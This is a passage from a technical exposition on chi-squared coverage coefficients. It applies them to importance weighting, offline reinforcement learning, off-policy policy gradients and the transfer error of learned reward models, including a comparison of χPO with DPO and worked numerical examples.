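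In *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2021) shrink the weights smoothly by replacing w with w/(1 − λ + λw), where λ is between 0 and 1, so that no weight exceeds 1/λ. They prove that with plain weights, the probability of a large error can fall only polynomially with the size of the error, whereas with shrunken weights and a well-chosen λ it falls exponentially. With C = 10, n = 10,000 and a function between −1 and 1, the plain estimate is guaranteed to be within 1 of the true value with probability 99.9%. With the shrunken weights, the estimate is guaranteed to exceed the true value by at most about 0.25 with the same probability.

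The best λ depends on C, which Metelli and colleagues note can be hard to compute even when both distributions are known. Estimating C from the raw weights brings back the heavy tails, so they estimate it from shrunken weights and choose λ to match. Their guarantee for this method requires a finite third moment of w and a large enough sample.

When developers don't know w, they can estimate the two densities separately and divide one by the other, but this works poorly for inputs with many features. They usually do better to estimate the ratio directly, for example by training a classifier to tell training inputs from target inputs. Most theory assumes that the ratio is bounded, but *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses the case where it is not. Whichever method they use, developers have the fewest training inputs where w is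 largest, and smoothing or regularisation tends to flatten the estimate there, much as a cap would.

Developers can also correct partly for the shift by raising the weights to a power between 0, which ignores the shift, and 1, which corrects for it fully. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on the size of the shift, the tails of w, how accurately w is estimated, the noise and how misspecified the model is. Developers don't know these in advance, so they commonly choose the power by weighted cross-validation, which also relies on the estimated weights.

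## Policies that act over many steps, and coverage in offline reinforcement learning

A policy for controlling a robot, playing a game or treating a patient makes many decisions in a row, and each decision affects which situations come next. A new policy that differs only slightly from the old one at each step may therefore lead to quite different situations. When we apply the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, we can count either a whole sequence of states and actions or a single step in it as one situation. This choice can change C by many orders of magnitude.

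### The occupancy measure

At step t (counting from 0), an agent observes a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r(s_t, a_t). Its return is the sum of all rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t for a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The occupancy measure of a policy π is the distribution

d^π(s, a) = (1−γ) · Σ γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where the sum runs over all steps. To sample from it, run the policy, stop after each step with probability 1 − γ, and keep the last state and action. With γ = 0.99, such runs last 100 steps on average.

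Averaging the reward over this distribution gives the expected return J(π), apart from a constant:

J(π) = E_{d^π}[r] / (1−γ).

In a task with a fixed number of steps H, the occupancy measure weights all steps equally, and the return is H times the average reward.

The return is thus an average over single moments, so the bound applies. Let P be d^π and let Q be the distribution of state-action pairs in the training data. If a learned reward has error f, the resulting error in the policy's estimated return is at most √(C · E_Q[f²]) / (1−γ). With γ = 0.99, C = 4 and a root-mean-square error of 0.001, this limit is 0.2, compared with a largest possible return of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

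### Whole trajectories

The alternative is to treat each whole trajectory, from the first state to the last action, as one situation. The coverage coefficients of independent steps multiply, so a chi-squared divergence of 0.05 per step gives C = 1.05^100, or about 131, after 100 steps, and about 1.5 × 10²¹ after 1,000. The occupancy measures in this example differ only as much as the distributions at a single step do, so their C stays at 1.05 however long the task lasts.

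Importance weighting with trajectory ratios has the same problem. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, point out that the variance of these weights typically grows exponentially with the number of steps, which researchers call the curse of horizon.

The χ² divergence between two policies' occupancy measures is at most the χ² divergence between their trajectory distributions. An occupancy measure is the distribution of the state and action at a random time in a trajectory, with the time chosen by the same rule for both policies. The density ratio of a state-action pair is therefore the average, under Q, of the density ratios of the trajectories that could have produced it. χ² is the variance of the density ratio under Q, and replacing values by group averages cannot increase their variance.

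This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Passing two distributions through the same random process never increases the divergence between them. Luo and colleagues prove this for χ² with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. They also prove a convexity result, which implies that the divergence between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the weighted average of the divergences between their parts. An occupancy measure is a mixture over time steps, so the divergence between two occupancy measures is at most the average of the divergences at each step. By the data-processing inequality, each of those is at most the trajectory divergence.

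Occupancy measures can have a smaller divergence than whole trajectories because different histories can lead to the same state. A chess position can arise through many orders of moves, and an occupancy measure counts them together. In a language model, the state is usually the whole text so far, so the last state contains every earlier choice, and the divergence at the last step equals the divergence between whole trajectories.

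### Compounding errors in behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. Developers measure the policy's errors in states the expert visited, but the policy acts in states its own actions lead to.

Suppose a task has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and at each step the clone's action probabilities differ from the expert's by a total variation distance of ε, averaged over the expert's states. We can simulate the two policies with shared randomness so that, as long as their trajectories have matched so far, they choose different actions with probability ε at each step.

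1. By step t, the two have separated with probability at most tε.
2. After separating, the clone loses at most 1 in reward per step.
3. Adding over the steps, the total loss is at most ε·(1 + 2 + … + H) = ε·H(H+1)/2.

With ε = 0.001, the clone loses at most about 5 out of 100 in a task of 100 steps and about 500 out of 1,000 in a task of 1,000 steps, so making the task ten times longer raises the limit a hundredfold.

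Luo and colleagues' version for discounted tasks bounds the total variation distance between the two policies' state distributions by γ/(1−γ) times the average distance between their actions. Converting from averages to returns adds another factor of 1/(1−γ), so the bound again grows quadratically with the effective length of the task.

The loss can grow this fast if one mistake leads to a state from which the clone never recovers. For example, a careful driver never drifts onto the verge, so the recordings contain no examples of steering back. If the clone drifts there, its occupancy measure puts weight on states the expert never visits, so C is infinite.

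A coverage assumption rules this out. Suppose the demonstrations include enough recoveries that the clone's own states have a finite C relative to the training states. Suppose also that the expert, taking over after any single wrong action, would lose at most B in reward because of it. Let e(s) be the total variation distance between the clone's and the expert's actions in state s. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, writes the clone's total loss as a sum over the steps of what its action would cost if the expert took over afterwards. Therefore

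loss ≤ H · B · E_P[e] ≤ H · B · √(C · E_Q[e²]).

This limit grows only linearly with H if B and C stay fixed. With H = 1,000, B = 5, C = 1.5 and a root-mean-square disagreement of 0.001, it is about 6 instead of 500.

The square root weakens the guarantee when the errors are concentrated. If the clone is always wrong in one state out of 1,000 and always right elsewhere, its average disagreement is still 0.001, but the root mean square is about 0.032 and the limit rises to about 194. Without recoverability, the limit can again grow quadratically even with coverage, because B can be as large as H.

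### Bounding the effect of many small changes

The χ² between two policies' occupancy measures cannot be bounded by the average χ² between their actions, which is easier to compute. In one example, a game has endless levels, where a right move leads to the next level and a wrong move ends the game for good. At each level, the reference policy finds the right move with probability 0.5 and the new policy with probability 0.72. The χ² between the two policies' moves is about 0.19 at every level, but its average over the reference policy's occupancy measure is only about 0.004, because that measure consists mostly of finished games.

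With γ = 0.99, however, the χ² between the occupancy measures is infinite. Level n contributes (1−γ) · (0.99 × 0.72²/0.5)^n to C. The number in brackets is about 1.026, so the contributions grow with n and their sum diverges.

Luo and colleagues instead use the one-step divergence to bound how much the average of one function f can differ between the two occupancy measures. Let k be the average χ² between the two policies' actions in the reference policy's states, and let δ = √k/(1−γ). Their argument goes as follows:

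1. The difference between the two occupancy measures comes from single altered steps. Each time, the agent follows the reference policy up to some state, takes one step with either policy, and follows the new policy from there.
2. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to the altered step limits the difference in averages to δ times a root mean square of f. That root mean square is over states that the agent reaches by continuing with the new policy, so the data do not reveal it.
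3. Replacing it with the largest value of |f| gives the simple bound δ · max|f|.
4. Applying the first two steps to f² replaces most of the unknown quantity with one that the reference data do reveal. The bound becomes δ · RMS(f) + δ^(3/2) · max|f|.

Here RMS(f) is the root-mean-square of f over the reference policy's states, with somewhat more weight on later steps. The average k must be equally small under this second weighting.

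With γ = 0.99, k = 10⁻⁶, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 and a largest error of 1, δ is 0.1. The simple bound is 0.1 and the refined one is about 0.033. Repeating the argument introduces averages of f⁴, f⁸ and so on, and the factor multiplying the largest error approaches δ², so the largest error never disappears from the bound.

The condition on the policies is strict. At k = 0.05, the value in the trajectory example, δ is about 22 and the bound is useless. When the effective length is 100 steps, k must be below about 0.0001 for the bound to be useful. In Luo and colleagues' algorithm, f measures the error in the next state's value under the learned model of the environment.

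### From errors on logged data to errors in the return

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record of states, actions, rewards and next states, without running new experiments. Hospitals and robot developers use it when experiments are expensive or dangerous. Let Q be the distribution of recorded state-action pairs. We want to predict the return of a policy π that nobody has run, so P is d^π.

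A common approach is to fit a value function v(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The correct value function satisfies the Bellman equation, by which the value now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value at the next step. The Bellman error is the amount by which v violates this equation:

f(s, a) = v(s, a) − r(s, a) − γ · E[v(s′, a′)],

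where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π takes there. Let v₀ be the average of v over starting states and π's first actions, which is the return that v predicts. The error in this prediction follows in four steps.

1. Averaging v(s, a) − γ·v(s′, a′) over the occupancy measure of π gives (1−γ)·v₀, because each step's discounted next value cancels the value one step later.
2. Averaging r(s, a) gives (1−γ)·J(π).
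3. Subtracting gives v₀ − J(π) = E_P[f]/(1−γ).
4. By Cauchy-Schwarz, |v₀ − J(π)| ≤ √(C · E_Q[f²]) / (1−γ).

The error in the return is therefore at most the root-mean-square Bellman error on the logged data, multiplied by √C and by the effective length of the task. The bound contains no trajectory ratio because the Bellman equation accounts for how one step leads to the next.

Measuring E_Q[f²] is harder than measuring an ordinary squared error. The data contain one random next state for each recorded action, so the squared difference between v(s, a) and r + γ·v(s′, a′) includes the randomness of the next state as well as the Bellman error. Bellman residual minimisation removes the excess by subtracting the smallest squared error that any available function achieves when predicting the same targets. This works if the available functions include the average target for every candidate v, a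 condition called Bellman completeness. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* gives the resulting bound for a finite set of M candidate functions. With n recorded transitions and failure probability η, the error in the return is at most a constant times

(v_max/(1−γ)) · √(C · log(M/η)/n),

where v_max is the largest possible return.

### All-policy coverage, single-policy coverage and pessimism

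Learning a policy requires more than evaluating one, because the learner compares many policies and can choose a poor one if it overestimates that policy's value.

One solution is to require all-policy coverage. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) defines this condition, called concentrability, as a limit on the density ratio between any policy's state-action distribution, at any step, and the data distribution. Single-policy coverage requires the same limit for only one policy, usually a good one that the learner hopes to match. Both definitions limit the maximum density ratio, so versions that limit C instead are weaker requirements.

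All-policy coverage is rarely realistic. Che notes that in Go, almost every state-action pair can be reached by some policy. Data spread evenly over all the pairs would provide all-policy coverage, but the density ratios would be as large as the number of pairs, and so would the amount of data needed.

Pessimism replaces the requirement for all policies with one for a single policy. Let Ĵ(π) be the estimated return of π, and let u(π) be a limit on the error of that estimate, such as the Bellman bound above. A pessimistic learner chooses the policy π̂ with the highest value of Ĵ(π) − u(π). For any other policy π,

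J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − u(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) − u(π) ≥ J(π) − 2u(π).

The first and last inequalities use the error limits, and the middle one holds because π̂ maximises Ĵ − u. The chosen policy is at most 2u(π) worse than π, a bound that depends only on how well the data cover π. A learner that maximises Ĵ alone has the weaker guarantee J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − u(π) − u(π̂), which also requires the data to cover whatever policy it chooses.

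Suppose γ = 0.99 and the root-mean-square Bellman error on the data is at most 0.001 for every candidate policy. A good policy with C = 4 then has an error limit of 0.2, and another candidate with C = 10,000 has a limit of 10. A learner that simply maximises estimated value might choose the second policy and lose up to 10.2 compared with the first, while the pessimistic learner loses at most 0.4. However, the pessimistic learner may reject an excellent policy merely because the data cover it poorly.

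Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond State-wise Mirror Descent*, show where each assumption enters when the learner improves its policy gradually. Let π_c be the policy to match, π̂ the learned policy, and v a value function for π̂ with Bellman error f. The difference J(π_c) − J(π̂) is then 1/(1−γ) times the sum of three terms:

- the average advantage, according to v, of π_c's actions over π̂'s, in states that π_c visits
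- minus the average of f over π_c's occupancy measure
- the average of f over π̂'s occupancy measure.

The last term is proportional to how much v overestimates the return of π̂. A pessimistic v keeps this term small even without data on the states π̂ visits. Single-policy coverage limits the second term.

Even with good coverage, the first term can be zero over the data and large over π_c's states, because it averages positive and negative amounts. A learner that can set its actions separately in each state can make this term small everywhere. But a neural network policy shares parameters across states, so an update that improves its actions in one state may worsen them in another. Li and colleagues construct two one-step problems with well-covered data and show that no update rule from a broad class, those that use only statistics of the data distribution, can succeed on both. This holds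 even with unlimited data and exact value functions.

The Cauchy-Schwarz bound avoids this same difficulty by starting from a squared error. One of Li and colleagues' remedies therefore chooses the policy update by least-squares regression, which requires an extra assumption about how well the policy's parameters can express the value function. A second remedy, based on distributionally robust optimisation, is connected to behaviour cloning when the data come from the policy to match.

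Offline learning needs assumptions beyond coverage to be practical. Che surveys which combinations of assumptions allow a learner to succeed with an amount of data that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. All-policy coverage suffices if the function class also satisfies Bellman completeness. If the class merely contains the true value function of every policy, all-policy coverage suffices with data from complete trajectories but not with arbitrary separate transitions. Single-policy coverage suffices with trajectory data in a linear Markov decision process, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

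### Coverage for the functions a learner can represent

A learner that uses a restricted class of functions may be unable to make the extreme errors that C allows for. For a class G of possible error functions, the restricted coverage coefficient is

C_G = sup over g in G of (E_P[g])² / E_Q[g²].

C_G is at most C, and it equals C if G contains the density ratio w, because g = w gives equality in the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. If the actual error f belongs to G, then |E_P[f]| ≤ √(C_G · E_Q[f²]) by the definition of C_G. For offline evaluation, G is the set of Bellman errors that the candidate value functions can have.

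An explicit formula exists when every function in G is a weighted sum of known features, g(x) = θᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is the vector of features of x. Let Σ_Q = E_Q[φφᵀ] be the matrix of average products of features in the data, which we assume is invertible.

1. The average of g under P is θᵀE_P[φ], and the average of g² under Q is θᵀΣ_Qθ.
2. By Cauchy-Schwarz for vectors, applied to Σ_Q^(1/2)θ and Σ_Q^(−1/2)E_P[φ], (θᵀE_P[φ])² ≤ (θᵀΣ_Qθ) · (E_P[φ]ᵀ Σ_Q⁻¹ E_P[φ]).
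3. Setting θ = Σ_Q⁻¹E_P[φ] makes the two sides equal, so C_G = E_P[φ]ᵀ Σ_Q⁻¹ E_P[φ].

Only the average feature vector under P matters, so the target policy can visit many states absent from the data, as long as that average resembles combinations of features that the data contain.

For the normal distribution shifted by three standard deviations, C is e⁹, or about 8,103. If the error is a straight line in x, the features are (1, x). Their average under P is (1, 3), and Σ_Q is the identity matrix, so C_G = 1 + 9 = 10. For a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the bound is then about 0.032 using C_G, compared with 0.90 using C.

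This advantage shrinks gradually as the class gets richer. For polynomials of degree D, C_G is the sum of 9^j/j! for j from 0 to D, because the first D + 1 Hermite polynomials form uncorrelated features under Q.

| Possible error functions | C_G | Bound for a root-mean-square error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 10 | 0.032 |
| Quadratics | 50.5 | 0.071 |
| Cubics | 172 | 0.131 |
| Polynomials of degree 5 | 937 | 0.306 |
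| All functions | 8,103 | 0.900 |

At the other extreme, each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 otherwise. Then E_P[φ] is the list of probabilities under P, and Σ_Q is a diagonal matrix of the probabilities under Q. The formula becomes Σ P(s, a)²/Q(s, a), which is C.

The smaller coefficient applies only if f belongs to the class. If the true relationship has a bump near x = 3 that no straight line can follow, the error contains the same bump, and the factor of 10 no longer applies. In offline evaluation, Bellman completeness keeps the error within the class, because both v and its target are then weighted sums of the features. Adding features makes the class more likely to contain the true value function, but it also raises C_G and, as Che points out, can break completeness.

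Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators*, use this coefficient to analyse a popular method for predicting a policy's return. Fitted Q-evaluation starts with the last step of a task and works backwards. At each step it fits a value function to the observed reward plus the value that it has already estimated for the next step. For linear functions, Duan and colleagues had proved in 2020 that with N recorded transitions the error is at most about a constant times

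(1/√N) · Σ (H − h + 1) · √C_h,

where C_h is the restricted coefficient for the state-action distribution at step h, and the sum runs over the steps. An error at an early step counts for more because more of the task depends on it. No linear method can improve on the dominant term in the worst case.

Zhang and colleagues extended the result to smooth function classes, including neural networks. With enough data, the fitted parameters are close to the correct ones, and the network's output changes almost linearly with small changes in the parameters. The relevant error functions are the ones these small changes produce. They also proved a matching Cramér-Rao lower bound, and they did not need the density ratio to be bounded.

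### Coverage without Bellman completeness

*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* asks what replaces the linear coefficient if the true value function of π is linear in the features but Bellman completeness fails. The standard method for this case, LSTDQ, finds weights θ for which the Bellman errors on the data are uncorrelated with every feature. This amounts to solving a system of equations Aθ = b, where

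A = E_Q[φ(s, a) · (φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, a′))ᵀ] and b = E_Q[φ(s, a) · r].

Earlier bounds depended on the smallest singular value of A, which measures how close the system is to having no unique solution. Changing a feature's units changes this value but not the predictions. The value also doesn't depend on where the task starts, so it can't be used to tell whether the data cover the states that matter.

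The 2026 analysis replaces it with a coefficient called feature-dynamics coverage. Let B be the matrix that best predicts the next feature vector from the current one on the data, and let φ₀ be the average feature vector at the start. Repeatedly applying B produces a simplified forecast of the features: φ₀, Bφ₀, B²φ₀ and so on. Their discounted average, m = (1−γ)·Σ γ^t B^t φ₀, plays the role of an occupancy measure. The new coefficient is

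C_φ = mᵀ Σ_Q⁻¹ m,

and for large n the error in the return is at most about a constant times (v_max/(1−γ)) · √(C_φ · log(1/η)/n).

Several older definitions are special cases of C_φ. With one feature for each state-action pair, B gives the exact transition probabilities, m is the true occupancy measure, and C_φ equals C. If the features only sort states into groups, C_φ equals C computed with each group treated as a single state. Under Bellman completeness, the forecasts of average features are exact, and C_φ equals the coefficient E_P[φ]ᵀ Σ_Q⁻¹ E_P[φ] derived above.

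In general, though, the forecasts are only approximate. If B overestimates an upward trend, the forecast can grow without limit even though the real features are bounded. C_φ can be described as coverage of forecast features only if discounting shrinks the forecasts faster than they grow.

C_φ is also directly related to importance weighting. Methods that estimate a density ratio from the same features give the weight function w*(s, a) = (1−γ)·φ₀ᵀA⁻¹φ(s, a), and C_φ equals E_Q[(w*)²]. The coverage coefficient has the same definition, but with the density ratio itself in place of w*, which is the closest substitute that the features allow.

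### Hidden causes

A density ratio between recorded variables cannot be used to detect the effects of unrecorded ones. Suppose drivers brake more often on icy roads, which also cause accidents, and the data don't record ice. Braking will then appear to be associated with accidents, even if the data cover every combination of recorded state and action well. The ice is an unmeasured confounder, meaning an unrecorded common cause of both braking and accidents.

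*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines two datasets, neither of which describes the target environment correctly by itself. An additional recorded variable, W, helps predict the next state but does not depend on the action. The first dataset shows how the next state depends on the current state, the action and W, but it has the wrong distribution of W. The second has the right distribution of W but the wrong transitions. In the first dataset, the action's effect is separated from that of the unmeasured confounder using an instrument, a variable that affects the action and influences the outcome only through it.

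Their algorithm then chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over all models consistent with the data. Because of this pessimism, the guarantee needs coverage only of the optimal policy. For each dataset, its coverage coefficient is 1 plus the largest χ² at any step between the optimal policy's state-action distribution and the data. If C₁ and C₂ are these coefficients and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of recorded episodes, the shortfall in return is at most of the order of

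H² · (√(C₁·C_W/(L²·K₁)) + √(C₂/K₂)),

leaving out logarithms and the dimensions of the model. C_W measures how well the first dataset covers the correct distribution of W, and it multiplies C₁ because the two shifts occur together. L lies between 0 and 1 and measures how informative the instrument is. With a weak instrument, L is close to 0, and the bound is large even when coverage is perfect.

### Off-policy policy gradients

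Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters to make highly rewarded trajectories more likely. They assume that the current policy produced the trajectories, but developers of language models often reuse answers from an older version to save computation. Cao and colleagues ask which updates on such old data leave the best policy unchanged, since an update that moves away from the best policy even with unlimited data must be wrong.

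One possibility is to weight each trajectory by its density ratio, but this brings back the curse of horizon. The other is to use a KL penalty. For the optimal policy under this penalty, the reward minus the penalty term is the same for every possible answer to a given prompt. Subtracting the average over several answers to that prompt therefore leaves zero for each of them, so the update is zero at the optimal policy regardless of which policy generated the answers. This argument requires each action to fully determine the next state, as appending a word to a text does.

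Cao and colleagues bound how fast this second method learns in terms of chi-squared coverage. For a finite class of policies, they prove that the shortfall in the penalised return after n prompts is at most of the order of √((1 + S)/n). S measures all-policy coverage and is the largest sum of χ²(d_h^π‖d_h^μ) over the steps h for any policy π in the class. Here d_h^π and d_h^μ are the state-action distributions at step h under π and under the policy μ that produced the data. The bound omits factors that depend on the length of the task, the size of the class and a limit on the penalty.

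Subtracting a slightly smaller average changes the guarantee. It adds a term to the update that imitates the logged answers, and Cao and colleagues show that this is equivalent to optimising against the most pessimistic reward model that still fits the data. If the policy class is closed under a certain kind of mixing, the shortfall relative to any one policy π is at most of the order of (S_π + a complexity term)/√n. S_π is the same sum for π alone, so single-policy coverage suffices. The divergence here appears outside the square root, as in the additive form of the bound with λ proportional to 1/√n.

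For language models, however, S_π can still grow exponentially with length, because the state at step h contains all the earlier words. If the words are independent and each has a χ² of 0.05, the divergence at step h is 1.05^h − 1. These divergences add up to about 2,640 over 100 words, so S_π/√n falls below 1 only after about seven million prompts, even before multiplying by the constant.

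## Learned reward models: how far their accuracy transfers

When developers train a language model on a reward learned from human feedback, Q is the distribution of prompts and answers in the reward model's data, and P is the distribution that the new policy produces. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the learned and the true reward under Q. By the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, the average learned reward under the new policy differs from the average true reward by at most √C·ε.

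Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.05, and training raises the average learned reward from 0.5 to 0.8. If C is 4, the average true reward is at least 0.7, so the policy has improved. If C is 100, the average true reward could be as low as 0.3, and the policy may have become worse.

### What comparisons reveal about the error

Developers can't measure ε directly. Tang and colleagues point out that it depends on the true reward, which pairwise labels usually do not reveal. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of such choices, a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Because only the difference in reward matters, adding a term that depends only on the prompt changes no preference, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. For example, a reward model could score every answer to medical questions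 0.3 too high and still predict people's choices perfectly.

Reward model errors that depend only on the prompt don't affect a comparison of two policies on the same prompts, because they change both scores equally. The centred form of the bound, applied within each prompt, excludes these errors. If the distribution of prompts stays the same, the error in the estimated improvement over the reference policy is at most √(χ²·V), where V is the variance of the reward model's error among the reference policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts.

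V is half the mean squared error in the reward difference between two independently drawn answers, so comparisons carry information about it. But each label shows only which answer was preferred, not by how much, so any estimate of V relies on the Bradley-Terry model being right.

Developers who have numerical scores for each answer can fit either the scores or the differences between them. Lee and colleagues prove that fitting differences removes the error caused by terms that depend only on the prompt. But with linear reward models, it can also make the estimate noisier, so neither choice is always better.

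### The reward error within the full objective

Reward error is only one reason why the result of training can differ from what developers measured. Their objective is the average learned reward minus β times the log density ratio between the new policy and the reference policy. They estimate it from n prompts with K sampled answers each, and they usually clip the log ratio to lie between −τ and τ, so that a few extreme answers do not destabilise training. Tang and colleagues bound the gap between this estimate and the true-reward objective by the sum of three errors:

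- The sampling error comes from using finitely many prompts and answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most (1 + 2βτ) · (√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))).
- The reward shift error is at most √C·ε.
- The clipping error is at most β times the average amount by which the size of the log ratio exceeds τ.

With 10,000 prompts, four answers each, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is at most about 0.044. If 1% of answers exceed the clipping threshold, by 5 on average, the clipping error is at most 0.0025. With ε = 0.1 and C = 4, the reward shift error is at most 0.2, and testing on more prompts does not reduce this bound. Preference data can reduce it, since more data lowers ε and data closer to the new policy's answers lowers C.

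Tang and colleagues also split the coverage coefficient into a factor for prompts and a factor for the policy:

C ≤ C_prompt · C_policy.

C_prompt compares the prompts in use with those in the preference data. C_policy is the coverage coefficient between the new policy's answers and the reference policy's, at the prompt where it is largest. If C_prompt is 1.5 and C_policy is 4, then C is at most 1.5 × 4 = 6, and the reward model's error can grow by a factor of at most √6, or about 2.45.

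This limit can be very loose because it uses the worst prompt. Suppose the prompts have not shifted, and the policy's coefficient is 4 on 99.9% of them and 10,000 on the rest. C is then about 14, while the product is 10,000.

### χ²-Preference Optimization

If the error grows with √C, developers could penalise C during training. Huang and colleagues do this with χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), a small change to the popular method Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. It trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

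1. Let w(a) be the density ratio of answer a between the new policy and the reference policy. For a given prompt, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β satisfies r(a) = β·log w(a) + Z, where Z is the same for every answer.
2. The difference in reward between two answers is therefore β·(log w(a) − log w(b)).
3. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of each recorded choice in terms of the policy alone. DPO picks the policy that makes the recorded choices most likely.

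χPO starts from a different objective, in which the policy maximises

E_P[r] − β·(½χ²(P‖Q) + KL(P‖Q)),

where Q now pairs each prompt with the reference policy's answers. The penalty is the average under Q of g(w) = ½(w−1)² + w·log w. The same reasoning as in DPO gives r(a) = β·g′(w(a)) + Z, and the derivative g′(w) is w + log w. This is the link function, which connects density ratios to rewards. χPO therefore replaces log w in DPO's training loss with w + log w. It also clips the difference between the two answers' implied rewards to at most twice the largest possible reward.

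The KL term keeps every answer possible under the best policy, because the term's slope falls without limit as w approaches zero. Under a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy may give some low-reward answers a probability of exactly zero, and the equation in step 1 then fails for those answers. Huang and colleagues show that the KL term can have any positive weight up to that of the chi-squared term without changing the guarantee.

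### How the penalty cancels the transfer error

The proof is easiest to follow for a learner that has a separate reward model r̂ and maximises E_P[r̂] − β·C. Let P̂ be the policy it finds, with coverage coefficient Ĉ. Let P* be any policy we want to match, with coefficient C*, and let J be the average true reward.

1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, r̂ overestimates P̂ by at most ε√Ĉ and underestimates P* by at most ε√C*. So J(P*) − J(P̂) is at most E_{P*}[r̂] − E_{P̂}[r̂] + ε√C* + ε√Ĉ.
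2. Since P̂ maximises the penalised objective, E_{P*}[r̂] − E_{P̂}[r̂] is at most βC* − βĈ.
3. Whatever Ĉ is, ε√Ĉ − βĈ is at most ε²/(4β).
4. Combining these gives J(P*) − J(P̂) ≤ ε√C* + βC* + ε²/(4β).

The learned policy's coefficient, Ĉ, no longer appears because the transfer error grows with √Ĉ, while the penalty grows with Ĉ and eventually outweighs it. A KL penalty would leave ε√Ĉ − β·KL in step 3, which has no upper limit in general because C can be very large while KL is small.

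Of the remaining terms, βC* is the bias, or the loss from discouraging the policy from moving towards P*, and ε²/(4β) is the loss from overoptimisation. A larger β raises the first and lowers the second. At the best value, β = ε/(2√C*), the whole bound is 2ε√C*, the same guarantee that pessimism gives in offline reinforcement learning. With ε = 0.05 and C* = 4, the learned policy is at most 0.2 worse than P*.

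χPO has no separate reward model, but its policy implies one, namely β·(w + log w). Huang and colleagues prove that the policy is optimal for the penalised objective under its own implied reward, so step 2 still applies. With n comparisons, a finite set Π of candidate policies and a well-chosen β, the shortfall is at most a constant times

V_max · e^(2R_max) · √(C*·log(|Π|/δ)/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. R_max is the largest possible reward, and V_max limits how far the implied rewards of two answers can differ. The guarantee requires only single-policy coverage, whereas DPO's depends on the worst-covered policy in the set.

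### How far each penalty lets the policy move

The link function also limits the density ratio w. The rewards of two answers differ by at most R_max, so their values of w + log w differ by at most R_max/β. At least one answer has a ratio of 1 or less, where w + log w is at most 1, so no ratio can exceed 1 + R_max/β. With DPO's logarithm, the limit is e^(R_max/β).

With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 and about 22,000. At β = 0.05 they are 21 and 485 million, and at β = 0.005 they are 201 and about 7 × 10⁸⁶. Since C never exceeds the maximum density ratio, √C is at most 4.6 for the best χPO policy at β = 0.05. Both methods can still make bad answers exponentially rarer without increasing the bound.

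### An example with four answers

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four possible answers. Half the time, the reference policy gives a safe answer with true reward ½. A good answer with reward 1 and a bad answer with reward 0 each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The rest of the time, the policy gives an ordinary answer with reward 0. The learner knows that one of the two rare answers has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but not which.

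With a probability of about 13%, none of the 2n answers in the n comparisons is rare. The data then fit both possibilities equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. No method can reliably find the good answer in this case, since a policy that always gives it has a coverage coefficient of 2n. But a policy that always gives the safe answer has a coefficient of only 2, so a robust method should do nearly as well as that policy.

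The table shows the results for n = 1,000 when the learner has mistaken the bad answer for the good one. The shortfall is the loss in true reward compared with always giving the safe answer.

| β | Probability of bad answer, χPO | Probability of bad answer, DPO | Shortfall, χPO | Shortfall, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.4% | over 99.9% | 0.012 | 0.500 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 96% | 0.003 | 0.478 |
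| 0.10 | 0.3% | 13% | 0.022 | 0.067 |
| 0.15 | 0.2% | 2.6% | 0.067 | 0.030 |

At small β, DPO follows the mistaken reward almost completely. At β = 0.05, it also lowers the probabilities of the safe and ordinary answers, even though these are the only answers in the data. Several researchers have also observed that DPO can lower the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers in language models. χPO instead raises the probability of the safe answer from 50% to over 99%.

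At β = 0.15, DPO does better than χPO, because χPO's stronger penalty keeps too much probability on the ordinary answer. A fair comparison uses each method's best setting, which gives a shortfall of about 0.003 for χPO and 0.030 for DPO. In this example, DPO's best shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√n as n grows, but Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every β.

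### Conditions of the guarantee

The set of candidate policies must include the best policy under the mixed penalty, a condition called realisability. In practice, the language model must be flexible enough to represent the true reward through its density ratios. The implied rewards must also be bounded, or V_max is infinite. Developers can measure the range of these rewards and enforce a bound by clipping.

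The factor e^(2R_max) comes from the Bradley-Terry model. When one answer is much better than another, people choose it almost every time, so it is hard to estimate the exact size of the difference from their choices. The factor is about 7.4 when the largest reward, R_max, is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 5.

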